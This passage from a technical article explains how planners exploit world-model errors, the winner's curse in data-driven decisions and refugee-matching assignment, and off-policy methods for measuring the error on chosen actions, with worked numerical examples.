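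*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) states the goal as a condition the model must meet rather than a loss to minimize. A model is *value equivalent* to the real environment, for a set of policies and a set of functions, if one step of the value calculation gives the same result with the model as with the environment for every policy and function in those sets. Adding policies or functions leaves fewer models that qualify. If the set of policies includes only ones that move a robot arm slowly, a model can be wrong about every fast swing and still qualify. The condition is therefore useful to a planner only if the set covers every policy the planner might propose.

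### Why value-aware training often disappoints

Voelcker, Liao and colleagues (2022) report in *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that value-aware methods tend to do worse in practice than ordinary likelihood training. One reason they give is that a neural network value function is trained only on recorded states, so its values for other states are unreliable. A model can therefore predict an impossible state and still have a low loss if the network happens to give that state the same value as the real next state.

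The other problem is that very different states can have the same value. A cup 3 centimetres to the left of the spot has the same value as a cup 3 centimetres to the right, so a model that confuses the two has a value-aware loss of zero, even though the next movement of the plan will push the cup the wrong way. If the value function later changes, training may not be able to move the prediction back to the correct side.

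Their own loss avoids both problems by using only the slope of the value function at the recorded next state:

Σ (slope of V in dimension j)² × (predicted − recorded position in dimension j)².

For the cup on the wrong side, the slope is 5 points per centimetre and the error is 6 centimetres, so the loss is 25 × 36 = 900 instead of zero. Errors in the position of the cloth still add nothing to the loss.

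In a test on a swinging pendulum, the researchers kept changing the value function and retraining the model. The original value-aware loss worked best with linear models. With neural networks it diverged rapidly, while the slope-weighted loss did about as well as ordinary squared error. On harder simulated robot tasks, the slope-weighted loss did about as well as a leading method, and outperformed it when the model was small or the state contained irrelevant numbers. Farahmand also argues for value-aware training mainly for misspecified models, which cannot fit everything.

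Training a model to predict only the reward narrows the objective further and saves capacity, but it also discards training signal. *Models, Pixels, and Rewards* (Babaeizadeh, Saffar and colleagues, 2020) compared such a model with four designs that also predict future images, using the same recordings and the same planner for all five. The reward-only model scored 217 out of 1,000 on a running robot and 300 on a walking one, while the best image-predicting designs scored 503 and 731. On two easier tasks, every design scored above 900. Accuracy in predicting images was also a better guide to performance than accuracy in predicting rewards. A likely reason is that one reward per step gives a network much less information about how the world works than a whole image does.

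### Training on the regret of the decision

A *decision-focused* loss measures the quality of the choice that the predictions lead to. Elmachtoub and Grigas developed the best-known version in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (2022), for problems such as choosing a delivery route from predicted travel times. Their basic loss is the regret, and they also proposed SPO+, a substitute that is easier to train on.

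Take plan 8, which lifts the cup over the jar and is worth 82, and plan 10, which is worth 54. When there are only two options, SPO+ simplifies to

the larger of 0 and (true lead − 2 × predicted lead),

where the lead is the value of the better option minus that of the worse one. The true lead is 28. The table compares the original model, A, with three alternatives.

| Model | Prediction for plan 8 | Prediction for plan 10 | Sum of squared errors | Regret | SPO+ loss |
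|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 79 | 91 | 1,378 | 28 | 52 |
| B | 66 | 70 | 512 | 28 | 36 |
| C | 79 | 78 | 585 | 0 | 26 |
| D | 100 | 72 | 648 | 0 | 0 |

Model B has the smallest squared error but leads to the wrong plan. Training on squared error would therefore favor B over C, although C leads to the right plan.

Regret is difficult to train on. As model A's prediction for plan 10 falls from 91 to 80, the regret stays at 28, and it drops to zero only when the prediction falls below 79. Gradient training needs a loss that changes when predictions change slightly, and regret usually doesn't. Regret is also zero whether plan 8 leads by 1 point, as in model C, or by 28, although a 1-point lead could easily vanish in a slightly different situation. SPO+ solves both problems because it falls by 2 for every point the prediction for plan 10 drops, until plan 8 leads by 14 points.

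Neither loss makes the forecast accurate. Model D has a perfect score on both, yet its forecast for the plan it chooses is 18 points too high. Decision-focused training is meant to reduce regret, but it can leave the overestimate unchanged or increase it.

Both losses also require the true value of every option, including the ones nobody carried out. These values are easy to get for delivery routes, since travel times on all roads are known afterwards, but a recording of a robot arm shows the outcome of only one movement from each state.

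### How accurate each plan's prediction has to be

Nair, Savarese and Finn (2020), in *Goal-Aware Prediction*, prove that a planner can tolerate larger errors on worse plans. Fix a tolerance t. The chosen plan's true value is within t of the best if two conditions hold:

- the error on the best plan is smaller than t;
- for every plan that falls short of the best by more than t, the error is smaller than that shortfall minus t.

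Under the first condition, the predicted value of the best plan is above v(best) − t. Under the second, the predicted value of any plan i that is too poor is below

v(i) + [v(best) − v(i) − t] = v(best) − t,

so it cannot come first. Plans within t of the best may have any error at all, because choosing one of them is acceptable.

With a tolerance of 10 points, the cup model meets these conditions for every plan except plan 10. Plan 10 is 28 points worse than plan 8, so the theorem allows an error of up to 18, but its actual error is 37.

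Nair and colleagues tested the idea on a task where a point has to move to a goal. A planner picked the best of 100 movement sequences using predictions that were exact except for random noise, which the researchers added to one tenth of the sequences at a time. Noise on the best tenth lowered the success rate sharply, while noise on the worst tenth made almost no difference unless it was very large. The noise had a fixed maximum, so a sequence that was worse than the best by more than that maximum could never win. With heavy-tailed errors and many more candidates, a few bad plans will have errors large enough to make them look better than the best plan, and the search will select one of them.

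One training method makes a network predict the difference between the goal and the current scene instead of the whole scene. Objects that are already where the goal picture shows them contribute nothing to that difference, which leaves more of the network's capacity for the rest. Any later moment in a recording can serve as a training goal, so nobody has to label rewards. The resulting models were more accurate than standard ones on the states that mattered for a task, and planning with them worked better.

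Zhang, Paternain and Ribeiro (2021), in *Sufficiently Accurate Model Learning for Planning*, let an engineer specify where accuracy matters. Training minimizes the average error over all recordings, subject to a limit on the error in a chosen region. In practice it minimizes

average error + λ × (error in the region − limit)

and raises the weight λ for as long as the model exceeds the limit. In one test, a controller had to bring a sliding object to rest at a goal despite friction, and the region was the area around the goal.

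| | Ordinary training | With a limit near the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, all states | 0.110 | 0.136 |
| Average error near the goal | 0.083 | 0.048 |
| Average error elsewhere | 0.113 | 0.146 |
| Control cost relative to starting distance | 5.66 | 4.57 |

The controller performed better with the model that had the larger average error. Far from the goal, the controller only needs to push in the right direction, but near the goal, a wrong friction estimate makes the object overshoot.

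A harder test used a paddle that had to keep a ball bouncing above a target. Here training minimized the error relative to the ball's speed, with a fixed limit for slow balls. The paddle lost the ball in 20.8% of 500 trials with ordinary training and in 0.8% with the new objective. Choosing where to be accurate helped most when the model was poor overall, as it was here, where the networks had to learn the whole bounce from data. When the researchers started from a rough physical formula and trained the networks only to correct it, the paddle never lost the ball with either kind of training, and the average distance from the target was nearly the same, 0.164 against 0.156.

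### Models trained to compare actions

Two methods from 2026 train the comparison between actions directly. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models*, start from the fact that a recorded movement really did produce the recorded next state, so a good model should not find that another movement explains it better. For each recording, training does the following:

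1. Measure the squared distance between the model's prediction for the recorded movement and the recorded next state.
2. Change the movement by a small distance ρ in the direction that reduces this prediction error fastest.
3. Measure the prediction error for the changed movement against the same next state.
4. Average the difference between the two errors over a batch of recordings, and add it to the training loss if the changed movements have the smaller errors.

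The changed movements are small adversarial examples. The model rated their outcomes as a closer match to the recorded state, but when the researchers ran them in a simulator, the outcomes were on average some distance from it. Such examples are almost inevitable when the changes are very small, because if a prediction is imperfect, some small change will reduce its error. But in several tasks they remained common when the change was five times larger.

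Wang and colleagues added the new loss to two existing models, LeWM and SMWM. SMWM also learns to infer the movement from the states before and after it. Success rates rose in all 12 comparisons, by 0.2 to 13.8 percentage points. The largest gain, from 82.0% to 95.8%, was for SMWM on a strict version of TwoRoom that does not allow passing through walls. When the planner had to commit to a single plan in that version, success rose from 25.8% to 67.2%.

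The smaller gains are less certain. The researchers chose ρ and the weight of the new loss separately for each task from 12 combinations, and they tested one trained model per method. If the 12 combinations were equally good and each measured success rate had a random error of 1.5 points, the winner's curse would make the highest-scoring combination look about 2.4 points better than it is. Three of the 12 gains are smaller than that. The best evidence that the method works as intended is a comparison using 5% of the data. On the task of moving a cube, success was 65.4% without the new loss, 66.8% when training changed the movements in random directions, and 74.0% when it searched for the misleading direction.

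The model in *Counterfactual Quotient Models* (Chen, Wang and Li, 2026) predicts only the *effect* of an action, which is its outcome minus the average outcome of all the candidate actions. Subtracting the average removes what the candidates have in common, so this approach targets the part of the error that differs between them. Min and colleagues found that this part could matter more for planning than its size suggests.

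The training data comes from a simulator that is reset to the same state once for each candidate action, with the same random events and later movements each time. The effects of the shared events then cancel exactly when one outcome is subtracted from another. Suppose random events add a variance of 100 to every outcome, and each action adds an independent variance of 1. The difference between two outcomes has a variance of 2 if the random events are the same and 202 if they are independent.

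The researchers tested this on four simulated bodies, with 64 random numbers that no action could affect mixed into the observations. The models had to pick the best of three or five first movements for a reward that was not used in training. The table shows the share of correct choices, with a direct predictor of each action's value for comparison.

| Simulated body | Random choice | Ordinary world model | Direct value predictor | Effect model |
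|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 33% | 25% | 99% | 99.98% |
| Reacher | 20% | 26% | 85% | 96% |
| Cheetah | 20% | 27% | 61% | 64% |
| Walker | 20% | 30% | 27% | 31% |

The test suits the method because all the vector models had to pass their predictions through a code of eight numbers, and the ordinary model used that code mostly for random events irrelevant to the choice. The effect model's advantage over a model that predicts values directly was much smaller. On Walker, which has the most complicated contacts with the ground, the effect model did little better than the ordinary one.

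### The search moves when the model changes

All these methods require some idea of where the search will look, but that changes when the model changes. Suppose the model overrates 20 of the plans within reach so much that they outrank every good plan. A developer carries out the plan that the search returns, adds the outcome to the training data, and retrains the model. If each round of retraining corrects only the rating of the plan just tried, the search will return an overrated plan in each of the first 20 rounds and a good plan in round 21.

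The developer may need fewer or more repairs than this. One recorded fast swing may correct the predictions for many similar ones. But repairing a model of limited size can make it worse elsewhere. In the test with the sliding object, the error away from the goal rose from 0.113 to 0.146. If every two repairs create one new overrated plan on average, the developer needs 40 repairs instead of 20. If each repair creates one or more, the process may never end.

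The region also moves in value-aware training, because the value function changes as the planner learns. A model that fits one version of the value function may be wrong for the next, so accuracy in an earlier region doesn't guarantee accuracy in the current one.

### Quantities that the objective leaves out

A model trained for one purpose can be badly wrong about anything irrelevant to that purpose. Suppose the value of a plan for moving a cup depends only on where the cup ends up, but a safety limit applies to the force on a nearby jar. A model that predicts the cup's final position correctly has zero value-aware loss even if it predicts no force on the jar. Anyone who later used the model to check the safety limit would be relying on a force prediction that training never checked.

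Even a perfect effect model would leave some safety questions unanswered. For example, it could not distinguish candidate movements that would all hit the jar equally hard from ones that would all miss it, because their effects on the force are zero in both cases. Chen and colleagues warn that the information their method discards may be necessary for safety monitoring. Ordinary training, by contrast, puts some weight on everything in the recordings.

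The method of Zhang and colleagues offers a partial remedy because it lets an engineer set several limits on the model's error at once, such as one for force and one for the region near the goal. This works only for quantities that someone thought of in advance and measured in the recordings, and a limit on the average error in a region still allows rare large errors there.

### Where no recordings exist

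Every loss described here is an average over the data, so it cannot correct predictions about cases the data don't include. If 10,000 recordings contain ten fast swings, a developer can make each count a thousand times as much, but the model still has only ten outcomes to learn from. If the recordings contain no fast swings, changing the weights cannot help. Farahmand's guarantee for iterative value-aware learning has the same limitation because it depends on how well the data cover the states that any sequence of policies can reach.

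Getting the missing outcomes requires trying the movements. Wang and colleagues trained models on 5% of the recordings for two tasks, Reacher and Cube, then returned to recorded states in the simulator and carried out the nearby movements that the model wrongly favoured. They did this twice, each time adding a tenth as much data as the model had started with. The retrained models planned better than models given the same number of random nearby movements from the same states.

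These movements stay close to recorded ones, so the method would not discover a fast swing if the recordings are all slow. A real arm also cannot return to exactly the same state to try something else, and testing the fast swing puts the jar at risk.

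## Why held-out accuracy, calibration and data splitting miss the problem

People who recommend a plan that a model has chosen usually offer evidence about the model instead of trials of the plan. The most common evidence is accuracy on *held-out data*, records that the developers did not use for training. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that a model can pass this test and several others and still predict large gains that do not exist. The paper examines policies that use a model's predictions to choose an action for each case, such as assigning a refugee to a city.

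### What published studies rely on

The researchers searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* for papers that estimated a model from data, used it to improve a decision, and reported the size of the improvement. A language model screened 875 abstracts, the researchers read the 111 papers that remained, and 55 met the criteria. All but two calculated the improvement with a model, and 35 used the same model they had used to choose the policy. The survey covers one journal and does not show how many of the reported improvements were false.

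Many of the papers gave no reason to trust the calculation. The others relied on one or more of these four justifications:

1. The model is accurate on held-out data, stable and calibrated. Stable means that retraining on another sample gives similar results. Calibrated means that about 30% of the cases with a predicted 30% chance of success do succeed.
2. Chance decided which action each recorded case received.
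3. The model family is rich enough to contain the truth, so the model is not misspecified.
4. One part of the data trains the model that chooses the policy, and another part trains a second model that evaluates it.

Of the 53 papers that used a model, 25 cited accuracy, 19 cited stability, seven cited calibration and four cited the use of separate data. Nine gave a confidence interval for the improvement, but none of the intervals accounted for the search.

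Even together, the four justifications are not sufficient, because a model with little bias on typical cases can still have a large bias on the chosen ones. Bastani and colleagues constructed two examples in which this happens. The justifications seem sufficient because an accurate model from a rich family should have little bias, and an evaluator trained on separate data should make errors unrelated to the choice.

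### An accurate line that leads to the worst setting

One of the examples can be pictured as a machine with a dial that runs from 0 to 1. Output rises in proportion to the setting, up to 100 units at 0.99, then falls steeply to zero at 1. The developers have unlimited noiseless records from settings spread evenly over the dial. They fit a straight line through the origin, which is misspecified because the true curve has a peak.

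The best-fitting slope is the average of setting times output, divided by the average squared setting. For a peak of height y at setting t₀, this is

[(1 + t₀)y/6] / (1/3) = (1 + t₀)y/2,

or 99.5 here. The line is off by 1.2 units on average and explains 96% of the variation in output. Its highest prediction is 99.5 units, at a setting of 1, so that is the setting the search returns. The prediction is almost equal to the best achievable output of 100, but the machine produces nothing.

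Moving the peak closer to 1 makes the model more accurate but does not improve the result. With the peak at 0.999, the root-mean-square error falls from 5.8 to 1.8 units, but the chosen setting still produces nothing.

Any other unlimited set of records gives the same line, so the model is perfectly stable, and an evaluator trained on separate records also predicts 99.5. Bastani and colleagues count the model as calibrated because it is so accurate, but it is calibrated only by a coarse check. Among the tenth of settings with the highest predictions, the average prediction is 94.5 and the average output is 90.9, a gap that many testers would accept. Among the top hundredth, the average prediction is 99 and the average output is 50.

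The researchers concede that such a sudden collapse may be unlikely with a single input, but they argue that real problems have many inputs and therefore many more rare combinations where a simple model can be wrong.

### A bias that comes from regularization

A richer model family would fit the peak, but rich models need *regularization*, a penalty or restriction that stops them from fitting noise. The other example shows that regularization can mislead a search even when the family contains the true model.

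Suppose an agency sends each refugee to location A or B. Each refugee has a personal trait x, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A refugee's true later score is 10x in either location, so no assignment policy can raise the average score. The model has one coefficient for the effect of x in both locations and another for any additional effect of x in B. Their true values are 10 and 0.

Nearly all past refugees went to B, where only the sum of the two effects matters. The records therefore show that the sum is 10 but provide little evidence about how to divide it. Ridge regression, a standard method, adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared effects. That sum is 10² + 0² = 100 for the true division but only 5² + 5² = 50 for an even one, so the method estimates each effect at close to 5. The model then correctly predicts about 10x in B but wrongly predicts about 5x in A.

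| Trait x | True score in either location | Predicted in A | Predicted in B | Chosen location | Error on the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −20 | −10 | −20 | A | +10 |
| −1 | −10 | −5 | −10 | A | +5 |
| +1 | 10 | 5 | 10 | B | 0 |
| +2 | 20 | 10 | 20 | B | 0 |

The model underrates A for refugees with a high x as much as it overrates A for those with a low x, but the search uses only the overrated half. Across all refugees, the policy's predicted average is about 2 points, but its true average is zero. If 1% of past refugees went to A, this fault adds only 0.04 points to the model's average error on typical records.

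The size of the fault depends on how rare A is compared with the strength of the penalty. Let q be the share of past refugees in A, and λ the weight of the penalty relative to the average squared error. When both are small, the false additional effect is about

10λ/(q + 2λ).

It is close to 5 if the penalty is much larger than q, and close to zero if the penalty is much smaller. If q is fixed, developers can remove the fault by weakening the penalty as they collect more data. Bastani and colleagues preserve the fault in their theorem by making A rarer as the data grow. The model's error on typical records then shrinks to zero, while the overestimate does not. The constants in the proof are loose, so it guarantees an overestimate only with more than eight million records, though the same mechanism can produce one with far fewer.

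### Why a second model repeats the error

Training a second model on fresh data removes only the errors that differ between the two models. Split each model's error on an action a into a bias B(a), which is the same for every training sample, and noise, which changes from sample to sample and averages zero:

- error of the choosing model = B(a) + n₁(a)
- error of the evaluating model = B(a) + n₂(a)

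The search favours actions for which B(a) + n₁(a) is high. The second model's noise, n₂, did not affect the choice, so it averages zero on the chosen action. But B does not average zero there, because the search favoured actions with high B.

The table shows an example with 1,000 equally good options. Bias and noise are independent and normally distributed, and the bias has a standard deviation of 1 across options.

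| Standard deviation of the noise | Overestimate by the choosing model | Overestimate by the evaluating model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.3 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 3.2 |

When most of the error is noise, a second model removes nine tenths of the overestimate. With more training data, the noise shrinks and the two models agree almost perfectly, but nearly all the remaining error is then bias. Close agreement between models is therefore poor evidence that a forecast is right, and so is a narrow range of results from many retrained models.

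This kind of bias comes from what the two models share, such as their design, their penalty or a gap in the records. Each of the 53 papers in the survey used the same model structure both to choose and to evaluate. In the cup example, two models of the same design, each trained on half of the operators' recordings of slow movements, could easily make the same mistake about a fast swing.

### Gains where none were possible

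*Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment* (Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues, 2018) proposed the best-known system of this kind. It predicts each refugee's chance of finding work in every location, then assigns families to maximize predicted employment within each location's capacity. The researchers used the same predictions to evaluate the assignments, and estimated that employment would rise from 34% to 48% in the United States and from 15% to 26% in Switzerland. They added that a randomized trial would be the ideal test.

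Bastani and colleagues built a simulated version of the American case in which no assignment could raise expected employment. A refugee's chance of employment was the average of a personal score and a location score. Suppose two refugees have scores of 60% and 20%, and there is one place in each of two locations with scores of 50% and 10%. Sending the first refugee to the higher-scoring location gives chances of 55% and 15%, while swapping the two gives 35% each. Both assignments total 70%. As long as each location receives a fixed number of people, reassigning them can change each person's chance of finding work but not the expected total.

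In each run, the researchers trained a model on 33,000 simulated refugees who had been randomly distributed across 43 locations, then used it to assign 1,000 new ones. They tried three kinds of model and evaluated each 250 times. The estimated gains were positive for all three. They were largest, around 60%, for the kind used in the 2018 study, which has a separate set of boosted decision trees for each location. Published estimates for real refugees range from 22% to 75%.

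Researchers had checked another published system's gains by retraining the model on *bootstrap samples*, which are random redraws from the same training data. In the simulation, this removed none of the false gain for the simplest model, a penalized regression, and only part of it for the boosted trees. It removed most of the false gain for a type of random forest, but in other set-ups the same method left large errors in both directions. Bootstrap samples reuse the same refugees, so the retrained models share some of the original model's noise as well as its bias. The simulation did not include evaluators trained on fresh refugees, so the evidence against those evaluators comes only from the two constructed examples.

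Inverse probability weighting, which uses no model, was right on average but too noisy to be useful. It counts only the refugees whom chance had already sent to the location the policy would choose, and with 43 locations there are few of them. Bastani and colleagues consider tens of thousands of records the most dangerous amount of data, because it is enough to train a model that passes the usual tests but too little to detect the model's errors from the recorded outcomes.

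The simulation shows that the usual evaluation would report a large gain whether or not one existed, but it does not prove that the published policies are useless.

### The reply and a randomized trial

Before publishing, Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to the 2018 research team, which began to estimate the gains without relying on the model alone. The results appeared in May 2026 in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026), which compares the original method with inverse probability weighting and with a combined method that uses recorded outcomes to correct the model's predictions. The table shows some of their estimates, in percentage points of employment, with 95% confidence intervals.

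| Refugees and type of assignment | Model only | Outcomes only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and models of the 2018 study | 13.2 | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) |
| 2016 arrivals, all assigned together | 8.4 | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |
| 2016 arrivals, assigned one by one | 6.8 | 8.9 (−2.1 to 20.0) | 11.3 (2.5 to 20.2) |

They ran ten analyses, each with three estimates that use recorded outcomes. All 30 estimates were positive, ranging from 1.6 to 20.7 points, but six of their intervals clearly included zero. The estimates are not independent, because the analyses largely reuse the same refugees. A large winner's curse would have made the model's own estimates consistently higher than the others, and they were not. The intervals are too wide to rule out a moderate winner's curse.

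Bansak and colleagues suggest that regularization may have protected them, because it pulls their models' predictions towards the average and can make real differences between locations look smaller than they are. The assignment can then be worth more than the model predicts. In the ridge example, regularization created a difference that did not exist. These results are compatible because the same penalty can hide real effects in one data set and produce false ones in another. A user cannot tell from accuracy on typical records which has happened.

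*AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, September 2026) provides stronger evidence from 2,000 cases that arrived in Switzerland between 2020 and 2023. Placement officers received the algorithm's recommended canton for a randomly chosen half of the cases, and a randomly drawn canton under identical quotas for the rest. They did not know which kind of recommendation they were seeing. Over three years, the algorithm raised the share of months in work by 2.2 percentage points (interval 0.05 to 4.33) from a base of 22.3%, a modest relative gain of about 10%.

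The 2018 forecast for Switzerland was an employment gain of 11 points. In the trial's closest comparison, employment in the 36th month rose by 4.6 points. We can't attribute the whole shortfall to the winner's curse, because the trial balanced nationalities across cantons, which ruled out many promising matches, and it placed people one at a time, with fewer facts about each and during a pandemic.

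The forecasts for the policy that the trial used are more informative. For arrivals in 2022 and 2023, the model predicted a gain of 3.0 points, and the measured gain was 3.9 (interval 1.1 to 6.7). For arrivals in 2020 and 2021, the model also predicted a gain, but the measured effect was indistinguishable from zero. In those years, the model's ranking of cantons was almost unrelated to employment in the upper half of the ranking, where the algorithm placed most people. The researchers had not planned to compare the two periods, although they had warned that the pandemic might weaken the predictions.

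### When each assurance is enough

Held-out accuracy is enough when the held-out records include plenty of the actions that the search returns. Otherwise, a user can bound the error under the new policy by multiplying the average error by the largest coverage ratio, as described earlier. In the ridge example, the past policy sent refugees with a low x to A 1% of the time and the new policy always does, so the ratio is 100. The average error of 0.04 points under the past policy therefore allows an overestimate of up to 4 points under the new one, and the actual overestimate is 2.

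Stability limits the overestimate if the model has no bias on any action the search can reach, because the spread between retrained models then measures all of the error. If that spread is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the best-looking of 1,000 options is overrated by at most about 0.4 points on average.

Calibration can be enough for best-of-N. Suppose the search draws its candidates independently from the typical distribution, and typical actions with any given predicted value are worth that much on average. The predicted value then works like a posterior mean, so the chosen action is also worth its predicted value on average. But the calibration has to hold at the very high scores that the search returns. With 1,000 candidates, the chosen action usually comes from the top 0.1%, and a tester would need 100,000 typical recordings to see about 100 of those.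 Calibration also has to hold for the options being compared. A model of refugee employment can look well calibrated because it distinguishes employable people from others, even if its comparisons between locations for the same person are worthless.

Random assignment prevents confounding, which is a different error. If officers had sent the most employable refugees to one city, a model without the information the officers used would overestimate the city's effect on employment. Random assignment doesn't correct errors caused by the model's design or its penalty. It is enough by itself only when each option has so many records that we can evaluate the policy precisely from the recorded outcomes, without the model.

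A rich model family is enough once the data on every option outweigh the regularization. In the ridge example, the false effect is 0.8 rather than 5 when the share of refugees in A is ten times the penalty weight, and it approaches zero as that multiple grows. The total number of records matters less than the number for the rarest option the search can choose.

Separate data are enough if the evaluating model is unbiased on the chosen actions, or if the evaluation uses real outcomes instead of a second model. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the second approach, which selects a policy using one part of the records and measures it using the outcomes in the other part. The search can also use the characteristics of the people in the test set, as long as their assignments and outcomes stay hidden. This removes the optimism from the estimate,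 though the remaining data may be too few to confirm the policy's benefit.

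## Measuring the model's error on the actions a search selects

The surest way to learn how well the selected plans work is to carry some out. If that is too slow or too dangerous, a tester can reuse old records, correct the model's forecast for the effect of selection, or bound the model's error along the plan's path. Each alternative requires an extra assumption.

### Carrying out a random sample of chosen plans

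Suppose the robot arm will work in many kitchens. The tester draws situations at random from those the arm will meet and lets the search choose a plan in each. The arm carries out every chosen plan, and the tester subtracts each plan's true value from its predicted value. The average difference is an unbiased estimate of the overestimate. If the errors have a standard deviation of 6 points, 300 runs are enough to estimate it to within about 0.7 points.

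An average can miss rare large errors, so the tester also counts failures, for example runs that end more than 20 points below the prediction. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on the failure rate of

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

If none of 300 runs fails, the failure rate is therefore at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. With one failure, the upper limit is about 1.6%, and with three it is about 2.6%. On a scale of 0 to 100, failures at a rate below 1% can add at most 1 point to the overestimate.

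The runs have to be independent. If all 300 took place in ten kitchens and the model's faults depend on the kitchen, the tester has closer to ten observations, and the limit is 26%. If an operator skips plans that look dangerous, the result applies only to a system in which someone skips the same plans.

The limit applies only to the search that produced the plans, run at the strength the tester used. In the earlier example, where the model overrates one typical action in 10,000, best-of-10 returns an overrated action in 0.1% of runs and has a 74% chance of passing a 300-run test. With the same model, best-of-10,000 returns an overrated action in 63% of runs.

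### Reusing randomized records

Old records can replace new runs if chance decided which action each record contains, with known probabilities. *Inverse probability weighting* gives each record the weight w = q/p, where q is the probability that the search picks the recorded action and p is the probability that the recording process picked it. This is the coverage ratio. With yᵢ for the true value in record i, the estimate is

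value of the search's choices ≈ (1/n) Σ wᵢyᵢ.

A *doubly robust* estimate starts from the predictions f of some model and uses the records to correct them:

value of the search's choices ≈ average of f over the search's choices + (1/n) Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − fᵢ).

If the weights are right, the correction equals, on average, the true value minus f over the search's choices, so f cancels out of the total estimate and can be any model. If f is right, the correction averages to zero even when the weights are wrong. When f is the world model, the correction estimates the model's overestimate, with the sign reversed.

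Suppose we record 100 movements of an arm that makes a fast swing with probability 10% and a slow movement otherwise. The search always chooses the fast swing, so fast swings get a weight of 10 and slow movements get 0. Each fast swing is worth 54 points. On average, 10 of the 100 records are fast swings, but chance might produce 13.

| Method | Estimate with 10 fast swings | Estimate with 13 fast swings |
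|---|---|---|
| Weighting alone | 54 | 70.2 |
| Doubly robust, f predicts 91 | 54 | 42.9 |
| Doubly robust, f predicts 56 | 54 | 53.4 |

All three methods are right on average, but an accurate f makes the estimate much less noisy.

The noise grows quickly with the coverage ratio. Suppose the value of a fast swing now varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 10 points. The next table shows how many records are needed for a standard error of 1 point.

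| Coverage ratio of the chosen plan | Weighting alone | Doubly robust, f off by 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,100 | 200 |
| 10 | 27,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 300,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 3 million | 100,000 |

Running the fast swing 100 times would give the same precision. In every row, the records in the last column contain about 100 fast swings, so old records save work only if they already include about as many trials of the chosen plan as a direct test would need. Weighting is better suited to a short list of options than to CEM or gradient search, which choose from a continuous range of movements. With a continuous range, the records almost never contain the exact plan, so nearly all the weights are zero.

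*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* suggests choosing a policy with its later evaluation in mind. The method weighs the predicted gain against the expected z-score, which is the estimated gain divided by its standard error. The policy with the highest expected z-score stays close to the one that produced the records and randomizes some of its choices. Choosing such a policy makes a modest improvement easier to confirm, but a policy far from the recorded one remains as hard to test as before.

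### Estimating the weights for best-of-N

For best-of-N, the coverage ratio is N u^(N−1), where u is the share of typical actions that the model rates lower. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, use this to evaluate searches over a language model's answers when nobody can see the probabilities of those answers. Their method needs one recorded answer per question, with its real outcome. They draw M further answers to the same question and count how many, L, score lower than the recorded one. If no answer repeats, the estimated weight is N times the chance that N − 1 of the further answers, picked at random, all score lower:

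w = N × C(L, N − 1)/C(M, N − 1),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If eight of nine further answers score lower, the weight for best-of-3 is 3 × 28/36 = 2.3. The further answers need scores but not real outcomes, and the same ones serve for every N up to M + 1.

The researchers tested the method on synthetic data with a deliberately inaccurate outcome model.

| N | Method | Size of the bias | Width of 95% interval | Intervals that contain the true value |
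|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Model only | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0% |
| 8 | Weighting alone | 0.002 | 0.097 | 94.0% |
| 8 | Doubly robust | 0.001 | 0.052 | 94.7% |
| 256 | Model only | 0.369 | 0.004 | 0% |
| 256 | Weighting alone | 0.002 | 0.377 | 88.7% |
| 256 | Doubly robust | 0.003 | 0.455 | 94.0% |

The model's own intervals were by far the narrowest and never contained the true value. The doubly robust interval was almost nine times as wide at N = 256 as at N = 8. At N = 256 it was wider than the interval from weighting alone, probably because the outcome model was poor. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the doubly robust intervals were narrower than those from weighting alone, which were 1.7 to 5.5 times as wide at N = 256.

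Schweisthal and colleagues also give a cautious rule for choosing N. For each candidate N, they calculate a lower confidence bound on the improvement over a single draw, widening the bounds so that they all hold at once. They then pick the N with the highest bound, or N = 1 if no bound is above zero. In a test where larger searches often did harm, this rule led to fewer harmful choices than picking the N with the highest estimated value. The rule's guarantee is exact only as the number of records grows without limit.

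### When cross-fitting makes the estimate more optimistic

All these estimates assume that the search did not use the outcomes on which it is now evaluated. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (Li, 2026) tests what happens when it did, for rules that choose whom to treat on a fixed budget, such as which fifth of a company's customers should get an offer. Li tried a common precaution, cross-fitting the outcome model, so that the prediction for each record comes from a model trained on other records, but the rule itself was still trained on all the records. In all eight settings with known effects, cross-fitting increased the bias of the doubly robust estimate by 16% to 36%.

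For example, a rule picks one of two options in each of 100 cases, and its choices are worth 50 on average. Only one option's outcome was recorded in each case, chosen at random with equal probability. The recorded option matches the rule's pick in 50 cases, and each of these gets a weight of 2 to make up for the cases that don't match. Their outcomes average 55 because the rule favoured options whose recorded outcomes happened to be high, so the weighted estimate is 55 when the true average is 50.

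A cross-fitted model is trained on other records, so that luck doesn't affect its predictions, and it predicts 50 everywhere. The doubly robust estimate is then 50 + (50 × 2 × 5)/100 = 55. For a model trained on the same records, the luck raises the predictions to 53 in those 50 cases and leaves them at 50 in the others. Its predictions average 51.5 and its correction is (50 × 2 × 2)/100 = 2, for a total of 53.5. Both estimates are too high, but the cross-fitted one is worse because its correction adds the full effect of the luck.

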